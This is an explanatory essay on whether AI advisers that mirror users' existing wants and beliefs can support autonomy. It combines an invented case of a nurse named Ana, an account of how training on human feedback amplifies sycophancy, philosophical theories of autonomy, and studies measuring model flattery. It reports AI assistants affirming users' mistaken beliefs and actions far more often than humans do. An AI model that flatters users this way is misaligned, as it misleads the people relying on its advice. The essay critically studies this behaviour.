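# Can AI assistance support autonomy if it mainly reflects what people already want and believe?

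## What is the worry about an AI that reflects its user?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for facts, computer code and letters, and also to ask what to do about a job, a marriage or an illness. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes personal advice as one of their most common uses. Prunkl's *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022) notes that the European Commission's expert group on AI put respect for autonomy first among its four ethical principles. Prunkl understands autonomy as a person's effective capacity for self-governance, meaning that they can act on beliefs, values, motivations and reasons that are in some relevant sense their own. Philosophers disagree about what makes these a person's own.

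An AI adviser could fail this standard in two opposite ways. It could repeat back to people the wants and opinions they already had, in better prose, or it could steer them by someone else's values, such as those of the company that built it.

### Ana's question

Ana, an invented character, is a 35-year-old nurse deciding whether to retrain as a doctor. One evening she tells an AI assistant that she is probably too old to start and never much wanted to be a doctor anyway. The assistant warmly agrees and praises her self-knowledge. It adds that hospitals need nurses with her experience and that there is no shame in staying with work she does well, and Ana goes to bed relieved.

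Ana's message holds a belief and a report of a desire. A belief is something a person takes to be true, and "too old" may be false, because medical schools may admit plenty of people her age. A desire is a state of wanting something. People can also be wrong about what they want, but information about admissions can't correct that kind of mistake. A preference ranks one option above another, as when Ana ranks staying above retraining. A value is something a person treats as worth caring about and as a reason for wanting other things. Suppose two of Ana's values are having a say in her patients' treatment and keeping a steady income.

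Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, sets out a version of decision theory in which beliefs and values come first and preferences follow from them. (Many economists start from the preferences and ask for no further justification.) The person lists the outcomes each option could lead to, judges how probable each is and how much they would value it, then multiplies and adds:

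$$\text{expected value of an option} = \sum (\text{probability of outcome}) \times (\text{value of outcome})$$

Suppose Ana rates staying a nurse at 60, qualifying as a doctor at 100, and starting but dropping out at 40. If she thinks she has a 30% chance of qualifying, the expected value of retraining is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58, so she prefers to stay. If she learns that the true chance is 50%, the expected value rises to 70 and she prefers to retrain, even though she values each outcome exactly as she did before. If an AI's reply doesn't correct her 30% estimate, she will still prefer to stay.

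How Ana uses a reply matters as much as what it contains. If she treats it as advice, the decision remains hers; as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) puts it, people who seek advice keep control over whether to accept the recommendation. She defers if she accepts the judgment because the assistant produced it, without seeing the reasons for herself. Delegation goes further, because she hands over all or part of the decision, for instance by letting the system choose which courses to apply for and send off the forms. When participants in that study were reading advice, they chose advisers that matched their reasoning more often than advisers that matched their decision. They were more likely to opt out altogether when the system was to act for them.

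### How a language model learns to agree

Ana's assistant runs on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting the next word, which it learns to do from an enormous amount of text. According to Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the advice of today's commercial models comes from both this text and a second round of training on human approval, called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

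The second round starts with comparisons. The model writes two replies to the same message and a person, the rater, marks the better one. From many such choices developers build a reward model, a second program that gives any reply *y* a score *r(y)*. A common method assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one reply to the other:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

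Developers then adjust the language model so that it writes high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying far from how it wrote before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to agreement. In the idealised case,

$$\text{new probability of a reply} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Imagine that only two replies to Ana are possible, one agreeing that she is too old and one correcting her, and that the untrained model writes each half the time. Raters like the agreeing reply slightly better, 60 to 40. At β = 1 the trained model agrees 60% of the time. At β = 5 it agrees about 88% of the time. A mild lean among the raters has become a strong habit in the model.

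The same arithmetic reduces agreement with the user when raters favour correction, so the effect depends on which kind of reply scores higher. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the top-scoring reply from larger and larger batches increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

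A rater may reward a mistaken reply because agreement feels kinder or spares the user embarrassment. The rater may also share the mistaken belief, since many people think 35 is too late to start medicine. The result is called sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter users, agree with them or argue for their views beyond what the evidence supports.

The strength of raters' preference for agreement is less certain than the mechanism. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters chose, although training on their choices also rewarded truthful replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies from three large collections of human comparisons. The share of cases in which raters preferred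 the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. They also found other sources of agreement, including the automated judges that can stand in for human raters and the user profiles that a deployed assistant receives along with the question.

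They also warn against a definition that counts all agreement as a fault. If Ana really never wanted to be a doctor, a reply that accepts this is accurate.

### The argument and the dilemma

Users have noticed the tendency. One person whom *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes calls AI "biased toward telling you what it thinks you want to hear". The reflection argument turns that complaint into premises:

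1. What the person, or people in general, already want and believe mainly fixes an AI adviser's answers.
2. Advice fixed in this way gives the person nothing they lack.
3. Advice supports a person's autonomy only if it gives them something they lack.

It follows that AI advice does not support autonomy. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise, and the premises are open to challenge. The word "mainly" in the first premise allows for some advice that does not reflect what the person already wants and believes, and that advice might be exactly what the person needed. Ana also gained confidence from her exchange. Whether confidence without better grounds counts as something she lacked, in the sense that matters for running her own life, depends on what autonomy is.

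In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) makes a similar argument about advisers that take a user's moral values as input and compute a recommendation. Lara argues that users need not understand how their values lead to the recommendation, so their moral abilities are unlikely to improve, and without the machine they would make the same decisions as before. This objection concerns the user's skill at deciding, while the reflection argument concerns the content of the advice, but in both cases the adviser leaves the user unchanged. Lang, who defends AI advisers, partly agrees, accepting that an adviser with no effect on its user would serve no purpose.

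Suppose the reply had instead influenced Ana by telling her that people ought to develop their talents to the full, and that she should therefore apply. Ana did not supply that value. It may have come from the company's instructions to the model, from the raters, or from whoever wrote the career advice in the training text. Lara also objects to machines of this kind, because when the designer's ethics determine the answer, the user's role is largely passive and the reasons for acting well always come from outside the user.

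One response is to personalise the adviser. Lang contrasts generic advisers, which apply a ready-made creed such as Stoicism or utilitarianism, with personalised ones, which learn a person's own values from what they say, write or do. Personalising does not remove the worry entirely, because a system that sets out to describe Ana's values may end up shaping them. People tend to defer to machines more than they should, and if Ana believes a false description of her values, she can come to fit it. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz also warned that a powerful company could use such an adviser to manipulate people. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) replied that a properly built adviser would take in information only from its user. But Lang conceded that outsiders would find it hard to verify that a product sold as personalised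 is no "Trojan horse for third-party values". Even a truly personalised adviser needs some commitments its user never chose, such as rules of logic, standards of evidence and a theory of how values change.

Together the two worries make a dilemma. An adviser that stays within what Ana already wants and believes adds nothing, while one that goes beyond this guides her choice by someone else's values. The second claim needs more argument, because a fact about admissions can also go beyond what Ana believes, and it is not obvious whose values a fact reflects. A defender of the dilemma can answer that somebody still chose which facts to mention and in what tone.

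### What "reflecting" can mean

The first premise also conflates at least four ways an adviser can reflect a person or people, and Ana would get a different answer from each.

The AI echoed the view she had just typed, so it told her she should stay. If she had written on a worse day that the ward bored her and she dreamed of medicine, it would have echoed that and encouraged her to apply.

A system could instead predict Ana's preference from data. Villiger compares this with a streaming service that ranks films by what a customer has watched. Suppose Ana's search history shows months of reading about medical degrees for mature students and two abandoned applications. The system predicts that she ranks retraining first and advises her to apply, whatever she said that evening. The prediction might be right. But it relies on her past behavior, and Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems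 and Respect for Human Autonomy*, ask whether systems that work from past and group-level data can be sensitive to a person's capacity to author their own life.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe another kind of adviser, which applies values the user has chosen to facts the user does not have. For example, someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle a cup but does not know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin end up. The software finds out and points to the right bin. All its recommendations have the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". Ana would enter her two values, a say in treatment and a steady income. The software might suggest an option she had not considered, such as training as an advanced nurse practitioner, who in some countries can diagnose and prescribe, while she stays on a salary.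 Giubilini and Savulescu hold that such an adviser would respect its user's autonomy, and they expect some of its answers to be surprising enough to make people rethink their principles. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* raises the difficulty that people's values often change and are not always held explicitly. The values Ana enters may therefore be a poor record of what she cares about.

Finally, a model may repeat what is common in its training text. The usual advice online for someone considering a career change in their thirties is roughly that it is never too late, but that they should talk to people in the job, save some money and decide in a year. A model that repeated this advice would give it both to Ana and to an accountant who wanted to be a chef.

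The first premise covers both AI that reflects the individual user and AI that reflects people in general, and these can have opposite effects. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that consulting AI made people's choices more alike on average, and that making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. An AI that only echoed its users would not tend to make their choices more alike, since each person would hear their own opinion back. Evidence that models repeat common views therefore doesn't show that they echo the individual user.

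The premises need different tests. The first can be tested by measuring how far current systems reflect the people who use them, and in which of these ways. The second is weaker if advice that leans towards a person's view can still inform them, or if advice that starts from their own values can tell them something new. It looks strongest where Ana's present preferences do not settle the choice, because an adviser that only reflects them would have no answer to give. The third premise depends on what makes a decision a person's own. It also sets only a minimum requirement, since advice could give Ana something she lacks today but, if she comes to rely on it, leave her less able to direct herself later. The other half of the dilemma depends on whether an AI can challenge her without taking over the decision.

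## What makes a decision a person's own?

Ana told the assistant that she never much wanted to be a doctor, and it accepted this. Whether that served her autonomy depends partly on whether the preference she expressed is her own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference someone's own, and under some of their accounts we can't tell without knowing her past.

Suppose that at seventeen Ana wanted to study medicine. A teacher told her that girls from her part of town became nurses, her parents had no money for a long degree, and by nineteen she no longer wanted to. She now remembers never having wanted to.

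Two well-known cases resemble hers. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fable of a hungry fox that can't reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them. The fox now has an adaptive preference, one that forms when someone adjusts what they want to fit the few options they have. Elster denies that this preference is autonomous, because frustration produced it without the fox choosing anything.

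The other case comes from Thomas Hill's essay "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973). Hill describes a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he likes and moves to a new city for his job. She is happy, and she agrees that women are men's equals. But she rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does she ranks them below his, because she believes a woman's proper role is to serve her family. Hill objects that she does not understand or value her own moral rights. She presumably learned her idea of a woman's role from other people, whereas the fox stopped wanting the grapes without anyone persuading it. Ana's case combines the two, because an option was out of her reach and a teacher told her where she belonged.

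### Wanting to want

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls simple wants, such as a cat's wanting to eat or sleep, first-order desires. People can also want to have a desire, or to be rid of one, and other animals seem to lack these second-order desires. Frankfurt cares most about second-order volitions, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, only to understand the patients, without wanting the craving to lead to action. That doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

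Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose bodies crave the drug equally.

- The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. It loses every time. When he takes the drug, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him.
- The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him.
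- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. His will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he wanted. Frankfurt holds that he still takes the drug of his own free will, because he has made the desire his own.

The account explains how people can have desires that are alien to them, and it does not prescribe what they should want. It also matters for AI systems that infer preferences from behaviour. All three addicts buy the same drug, so a system that relied on their purchases could not distinguish them.

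The main objection is that second-order volitions are themselves only desires. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a person couldn't be as indifferent to them as the wanton addict is to his cravings. If a third-order desire has to settle which second-order desire is really the person's own, a fourth has to settle the third, and so on. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. Watson thought that this reply either stops the series arbitrarily or concedes that the commitment, rather than the order of the desire, makes a desire the person's own. Frankfurt later accepted part of this criticism. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that he came to call his notion of decisive commitment "terribly obscure". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of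 Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he then appealed to satisfaction, an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards the motives that move a person.

Watson instead separates wanting from valuing. A person's values are the aims and principles that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life. An action is unfree when something other than these values drives it. Watson adds that upbringing can leave people with desires they don't value. Someone whose parents taught them that divorce is always wrong may still be reluctant to divorce after concluding that nothing justifies staying in the marriage.

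If Ana is content with wanting to stay, that preference is her own on Frankfurt's later account, and the teacher's remark doesn't matter. An occasional pang at the sight of a junior doctor need not make the preference any less her own. In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) imagines a sprinter who hears a shout at the starting line and briefly feels like not running, but has a policy of ignoring such shouts because spectators have played pranks before. Mele does not see how the stray desire makes her running any less autonomous. Watson's account requires more of Ana, since she must be able to defend staying as the better course, and a pull towards the familiar is not enough.

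The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups both views as coherentist because, on each, autonomy depends on whether a motive fits some state of mind that represents the person's point of view. On a strict version, neither the origin nor the content of that point of view matters. A fox with a human mind that was at peace with its new tastes would therefore count as autonomous, and so would Hill's wife. Many philosophers think a theory that counts her as autonomous has missed something.

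### Where the desire came from

On a procedural account, a person's desire is their own because of how they formed or endorsed it, whatever its content. Frankfurt's procedural account is based only on endorsement. If someone hypnotises Ana into preferring nursing and into being glad that she prefers it, she endorses her desire wholeheartedly, but her endorsement is as artificial as the desire.

Dworkin (1981) argues in *The Concept of Autonomy* that people are autonomous when they reflect critically on what motivates them and identify with it, and when the identification itself meets certain procedural constraints. Dworkin calls this second requirement procedural independence. Nothing may influence people in ways that make the identification "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice, 1999, *Personal Autonomy*), which hypnosis clearly does. Reath (1998) explains in *Autonomy, ethical*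 that any values are compatible with autonomy on this kind of approach, as long as one accepts them on one's own.

The word "alien" is a problem because parents, schools and friends influence everybody's reflection, and Dworkin needs a way to tell the influences that subvert it from those that improve it. His condition makes it important whether Ana's teacher was manipulating her or giving an honest forecast about a prejudiced profession, but doesn't settle how to tell the two apart. Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and are still clearly not autonomous.

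Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, offers a more definite test, which concerns the history of a desire. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. they were in a position to reflect on how it developed;
2. they did not resist that development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had;
3. this lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, unless they autonomously chose to expose themselves to it;
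4. the judgments they make in reflecting, and the desires they end up with, are minimally rational.

The third condition is meant to stop the regress. It requires only that factors such as drugs or emotional stress be absent, so no further layer of choosing is needed. The fourth rules out inconsistency and mistakes in logic. The test concerns only the process. If someone falls in love, for example, their attitude to how it happened matters, regardless of who the other person is. Christman also applies the test to an urge to sleep while he is writing. The urge is not autonomous, because he would rather go on working and no amount of knowledge about his tired body would let him resist it.

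His own hard case is similar to Hill's. A woman grows up in a culture that constantly teaches her that women should only ever serve their husbands, however unhappy or abused they are. She then moves to a society full of opportunities for women but stays with an abusive husband, though he tells her she can leave whenever she wants. Nothing restrains her except her own desires. Defenders of positive liberty, Christman's tradition, call her unfree because her upbringing gave her no chance to reflect on her values in light of reasonable alternatives.

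Whether Ana's preference passes the test depends on how she would react to learning its history. At seventeen she wanted to study medicine, but the wish faded after a teacher and a shortage of money got in its way. If learning this made her angry, and she felt that somebody had taken something from her, the preference would fail. If she laughed and said the teacher did her a favour, because she has since seen how junior doctors live, it would pass, provided she was thinking clearly and not at the end of a night shift. Similarly, if the fox learned that only the height of the branch had changed its mind, it might want the grapes again or be glad to have lost a pointless craving.

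The test works less well for the people who seem to need it most. A woman raised to serve others can also be taught to approve of being raised that way. Christman then has to rely on the third condition, and someone must decide which ways of raising a child inhibit reflection without assuming that nobody who reflects would choose to serve. He admits that the model assumes adults whose childhoods were free of manipulation, and calls this assumption highly artificial.

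Another difficulty arises after a desire has formed. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's argument that full autonomy also depends on how a person keeps a desire and how far it influences what they do. In a different past, Ana might have tried a hospital placement at eighteen, disliked what she saw of doctors' work and dropped medicine for good reasons. Nothing would be wrong with how her desire not to pursue medicine formed, but seventeen years later it might still survive only because she never reconsiders it.

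### Whether it matters what she wants

On a substantive account, autonomy also requires certain values, self-regard or responsiveness to good reasons. In one version, described by Reath, an autonomous person must be able to modify their values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones. In a 1987 essay on sanity and responsibility, Susan Wolf describes JoJo, a sadistic dictator's son who grows up at his father's side and comes to torture people on a whim. JoJo fully endorses his desires, but Wolf concludes that he is not responsible for what he does because his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong. Her argument is about responsibility, but it also applies to autonomy if governing oneself requires the same ability to recognise good reasons.

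Paul Benson looks instead at how people regard themselves. His 1994 essay "Free Agency and Self-Worth" reworks the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband makes his wife believe she is losing her mind. In Benson's version, the husband is a sincere doctor who relies on the bad medicine of his day. The wife keeps her intelligence and her values, but she no longer considers herself fit to answer for her conduct, and Benson argues that she therefore loses some of her free agency.

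Natalie Stoljar (2000) argues that the norms people absorb can undermine their autonomy. She discusses interviews with women who had risked pregnancy by not using contraception. Some had carefully weighed the disadvantages of contraception, including the shame of appearing to plan for sex. Their reasoning could satisfy a procedural test of autonomy, but Stoljar holds that they were not autonomous, because they reasoned from a false and oppressive idea of how women should behave.

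The wife in Hill's example is the best case for substantive accounts. She may pass every test of endorsement and history, and a substantive account can still explain why she seems not to run her own life. But people can govern themselves badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces accounts that require responsiveness to reasons to an intuition that when we do something very poorly, we don't really do it at all. Stated that simply, the intuition is doubtful. A gambler who ruins himself knowing the risks has made a terrible decision, but it still seems to be his own.

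Another question is who picks the values that some accounts of autonomy require. Freyenhagen argues in *Autonomy's Substance* that, at least in liberal societies, we should judge an account by whether reasonable people could accept the values it implies, rather than reject it merely for containing values. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks procedural accounts are neutral, since those accounts also favor reflection over unthinking loyalty. But reasonable people may disagree about whether serving one's family can be enough for a whole life.

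These accounts identify different possible problems with Ana's sentence. She easily meets Wolf's condition, because she can see the point of becoming a doctor as well as of remaining a nurse. She would fail Benson's if she says she "never wanted it" because she believes she isn't the sort of person whose ambitions count. Stoljar would object if Ana still accepts the teacher's rule about girls from her part of town. In that case, what the assistant praised as self-knowledge was an effect of the rule.

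### Other people and available options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that philosophers have traditionally linked autonomy with independence. This link can make autonomy sound like something a person achieves alone. In a relational account, autonomy depends partly on a person's social relations or on their readiness to answer to others.

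In "Rethinking Relational Autonomy" (2009), Andrea Westlund argues that autonomy requires a disposition to answer for one's commitments when other people raise fair challenges to them. If someone asks Hill's wife why her husband's wishes always prevail, and all her replies lead back to what he thinks, she is not answering for herself. Westlund would count another woman who lives the same way as autonomous if she took the question seriously and gave reasons of her own, perhaps religious ones. This explains the worry about the wife without implying that every woman who lives as she does lacks autonomy. One objection is that some people govern themselves well but hate explaining themselves. Westlund replies that answering need not take the form of an argument, and that not everyone has the standing to demand an answer. The assistant asked Ana nothing, so their exchange gave her no occasion to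 answer for anything.

Other people also affect whether someone feels entitled to an answer of their own. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat respect from others and self-respect as parts of autonomy, and they describe how a lack of respect from others can damage self-respect. A person who often hears "you are not capable of self-determination" because of the group they belong to may come to believe it. Ana's teacher made a narrower remark, but it could have affected her in the same way.

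Catriona Mackenzie's "Three Dimensions of Autonomy" (2014) combines most of these ideas. Self-determination requires freedom and real opportunities. Self-governance requires the competence to decide, along with desires and values that are authentically one's own. Self-authorisation means regarding oneself as having the authority to run one's life, which takes self-respect, accountability and recognition from others. Ana could have self-governance without self-determination if she knows her own mind but no medical school will take her. A theory this inclusive describes people well, but it makes it hard to judge how autonomous someone is overall. If autonomy needs all three dimensions in full, few people have it, and a person can lose it because of someone else's prejudice. If it comes in degrees, someone has to decide how far recognition can compensate for a lack of opportunity.

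Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) puts more weight on circumstances. An autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrates the second condition with a man stuck in a pit, who can choose only such things as when to eat or scratch himself, and a woman on an island who thinks only about escaping a dangerous animal. Neither is autonomous, however sincerely they endorse their choices. But Raz's conditions don't require any particular option. If Ana can choose among several decent careers, her range may still be adequate when medicine is closed to her, and we can't tell from her abilities and range of options whether her indifference to medicine is her own.

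Prunkl distinguishes between authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values, motivations and reasons are their own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency means that the person can act on them and has meaningful options. Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman are chiefly concerned with authenticity, while Raz's requirement of options concerns agency. Mackenzie covers both.

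An AI system can affect agency and authenticity separately. Suppose an assistant completes Ana's application for a senior nursing post in ten minutes. It has increased her agency without checking whether her preference for the job is authentic. Prunkl also describes ways in which AI could damage authenticity. Recommendation algorithms that pre-select what people see may lead them to adapt their preferences to the selection, and people's tendency to favour a computer's suggestions may strengthen the effect. If Ana's assistant only ever mentioned nursing courses, she could end up like the fox, adapting her preferences to the options available, though in her case the software would have hidden the alternatives. Prunkl concludes that watching what users do is not enough to detect manipulation, and that one has to find out whether they endorse their decisions when they get a chance to reflect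 critically on them.

### The dispute over adaptive preferences

Elster's claim about the fox is a problem for economists and governments, who often judge how well people are doing by whether they get what they want. If people who have little learn to want little, this measure will count them as satisfied. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made this argument about women in poor countries who accept less food, schooling or pay than men. An AI adviser that relied on these women's stated preferences would make the same mistake and help them settle for less.

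Elster did not condemn every adjustment. Someone can deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended, so the change is something they did. People can also learn by experience, as when someone moves to the country and finds they like it. The fox's case differs because the change happened without its awareness. As a rough check, Elster suggests that if a person is free to do something and also free not to, a lack of options can't explain what they want.

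Even so, adjusting to limits is a normal part of life. A pianist who injures a hand, gives up the concert stage and comes to love teaching has adapted to having fewer options, and few people would think she should keep longing for the stage. Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009, arguing that people can have good reason to act on the ones they would endorse on reflection. If he is right, a preference is not defective just because losing an option helped to cause it.

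A more serious charge is that the diagnosis is disrespectful, because it lets an outsider tell a woman that she doesn't really want what she says she wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have judged members of oppressed groups, as well as children and people with certain cognitive disabilities, to lack autonomy because they failed some criterion. Once someone is judged non-autonomous, overruling them starts to seem like help. Uma Narayan's essay "Minds of Their Own" (2002) discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who live in seclusion and veil in public. They complain that the veil is hot and restricting, but they also value the modesty and standing it signifies, and they know what they would lose by leaving the practice. Narayan argues that such women are bargaining within the limits they face, and that Western readers who see them as dupes have not listened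 to them.

Laitinen and Sahlgren offer part of a reply, though they are not writing about this dispute. They argue that we have a duty to respect people's autonomy because people have the capacity for self-determination, even if others have kept that capacity from developing. Otherwise, people would lose their claim to respect because of a discriminatory upbringing. So doubting that a particular preference is autonomous does not give anyone the right to override the person who has it.

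Serene Khader goes further in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) by not defining adaptive preferences by a lack of autonomy. In Khader's view, the preferences that should worry us are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and likely to change if the conditions improved and the person thought the matter over. A woman who eats too little so that her husband and sons can have more may be reasoning well and care about her own health, but see no other way to keep her place in the household. Khader's definition lets a development worker suspect that something is wrong while still treating her as a competent agent. The worker must then deliberate with her, and may discover that the suspicion was mistaken or that she needs an income of her own rather than advice about self-respect.

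This answers much of the charge, but Khader needs a conception of flourishing, and a critic can ask whose it is. Khader keeps the conception minimal and proposes working it out through discussion across cultures that includes the people concerned. This is more plausible for hunger than for disputed ideals of family life, so the wife in Hill's example, who is well fed and happy, is a harder case than the woman who starves herself.

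Ana falls outside Khader's definition because a nurse's life is compatible with basic flourishing. Her preference can therefore be adaptive in Elster's sense without being one that Khader would want to change. Neither Khader nor Narayan would support an assistant that told her "you really want to be a doctor." The assistant could still ask when she stopped wanting to be one, which leaves her free to talk about the teacher or to say there is nothing to tell.

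### Does advice have to add something?

The third premise of the reflection argument is that advice supports a person's autonomy only if it gives them something they lack. Frankfurt's unwilling addict suggests a counterexample. He wants to stop taking a drug, and he wants that desire to determine what he does. Suppose he writes down his reasons for stopping and has an AI system remind him of them every evening at six, when the craving is worst. The reminder contains no fact, value or reason that he didn't already have. If it helps him abstain, it has helped him act on the desire he wants to act on. If autonomy is the effective pursuit of ends one endorses, then advice that only reflects what a person already wants and believes can support it, and the third premise is false.

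A defender might reply that he did lack resolve at six o'clock. That is fair, but it contradicts the second premise, which claimed that advice fixed by what a person already wants and believes gives them nothing they lack. The third premise is false if "something they lack" means a new belief, value or reason, and the second is false if it includes resolve, time or help with forms. On accounts like Frankfurt's, no single meaning makes both premises true, as the argument requires.

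The case that AI assistance must do more than reflect what people already want is stronger if autonomy requires the ability to revise one's ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many accounts that stress a person's own reasoning hold that an autonomous agent can change their mind on discovering a good reason to do so. Strict coherentists reject this requirement and allow that someone can act autonomously from a desire so central to their identity that they could not will to resist it. On the more demanding view, Ana may need a reason to reconsider a preference she has held for sixteen years, and an adviser that treats the preference as settled will not give her one. If she is already trying to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully hold, which philosophers call aspiration, she needs a different kind of help.

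People can be able to revise their goals without constantly reconsidering them. If Ana spent last winter considering a career in medicine and decided against it, her assistant doesn't need to reopen the question whenever she asks about shift patterns. Advice that doesn't question her goals leaves her ability to revise them unchanged. Showing that the advice harms her would require evidence that steady agreement makes people less likely to reconsider their goals, or less able to.

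The table applies each account to an AI that faithfully serves a person's current preferences without asking about them or trying to change them.

| Account | Effect on autonomy | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: higher-order desires | Supports it, if the AI serves the desire the person wants to act on | It helps the unwilling addict to abstain. It harms him if it goes by his purchases and finds him a dealer. |
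| Watson: values | Supports it, if the preference expresses the person's values | It harms autonomy when it strengthens a habit or fear that the person would not defend in a cool moment. |
| Dworkin: procedural independence | Supports it, if the person came to endorse the preference independently | If manipulation produced the endorsement, the AI carries out the manipulator's work. |
| Christman: history of the desire | Supports it for desires that pass the test; otherwise leaves it untouched | The AI does not reveal how a desire arose. It does harm if it also discourages the person from finding out. |
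| Wolf: responsiveness to good reasons | Leaves it untouched | Serving a preference does not make anyone better or worse at recognising good reasons. |
| Benson: self-worth | Harms it, if the preference rests on a low opinion of oneself | Agreement confirms the low opinion. A person with a secure sense of their own worth loses nothing. |
| Stoljar: freedom from oppressive norms | Harms it, if the preference rests on such a norm | The norm gains a helper. Other preferences are unaffected. |
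| Westlund: readiness to answer | Leaves it untouched | The AI never asks for reasons. It does harm if it replaces the people who would have asked. |
| Mackenzie: three dimensions | Mixed | Practical help supports self-determination. Self-governance and self-authorisation depend on whose preference it is and how the person regards themselves. |
| Raz: abilities, options, independence | Supports it, if the AI makes good options easier to reach | It does harm if it hides options because the person has not asked for them. |

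## How far do current AI systems reflect the people who use them?

Ana's assistant agreed with her at once. The first premise of the reflection argument is that AI advice generally works this way, because what users already want and believe mainly determines the answers. Researchers have measured several parts of that claim, and some have much stronger support than others.

### Agreeing with what the user says

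The best-known measurement comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. They sent requests for advice to 11 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Another model graded whether each reply openly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is the number of approvals divided by the total number of approvals and disapprovals.

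The researchers also had human answers to 3,027 questions about personal matters, taken from advice columnists and top-voted Reddit replies. They write in their summary that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which is a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. According to their October 2025 preprint, people approved in 39% of the answers that took a side, while the models approved in 77 to 94%, with an average of 87%. The gap on these questions is therefore 48 points, and the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

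Depending on the model, though, 57 to 86% of replies neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, and the endorsement rate leaves these out. When all replies are counted, GPT-5 openly approved in about 39% and people in about 12%, with Mistral-7B and Qwen roughly matching people. Cheng and colleagues argue that a reply can also approve tacitly, by offering suggestions without questioning how the user sees things. When they counted tacit approval, every model scored above people. But tacit approval is hard to grade. Two trained students agreed on only 49% of the replies when they had to separate tacit approval from neutrality as well as approval from disapproval.

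The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The top human reply explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". On average the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. Human readers cleared none, but only because the researchers picked the posts that way. A coin toss would also clear about half, so the average alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering the writers or judging poorly. The differences between models are more informative. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a range from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, which suggests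 that the rate depends a good deal on how a developer builds the model.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified.

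After the live chat, people who had the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to mend things. In letters to the other person, 50% of those with an approving adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those with a critical one. Whether the tone was warm or mechanical made no significant difference to these judgments, nor did believing that a human had written the reply. Participants also rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to return for more advice.

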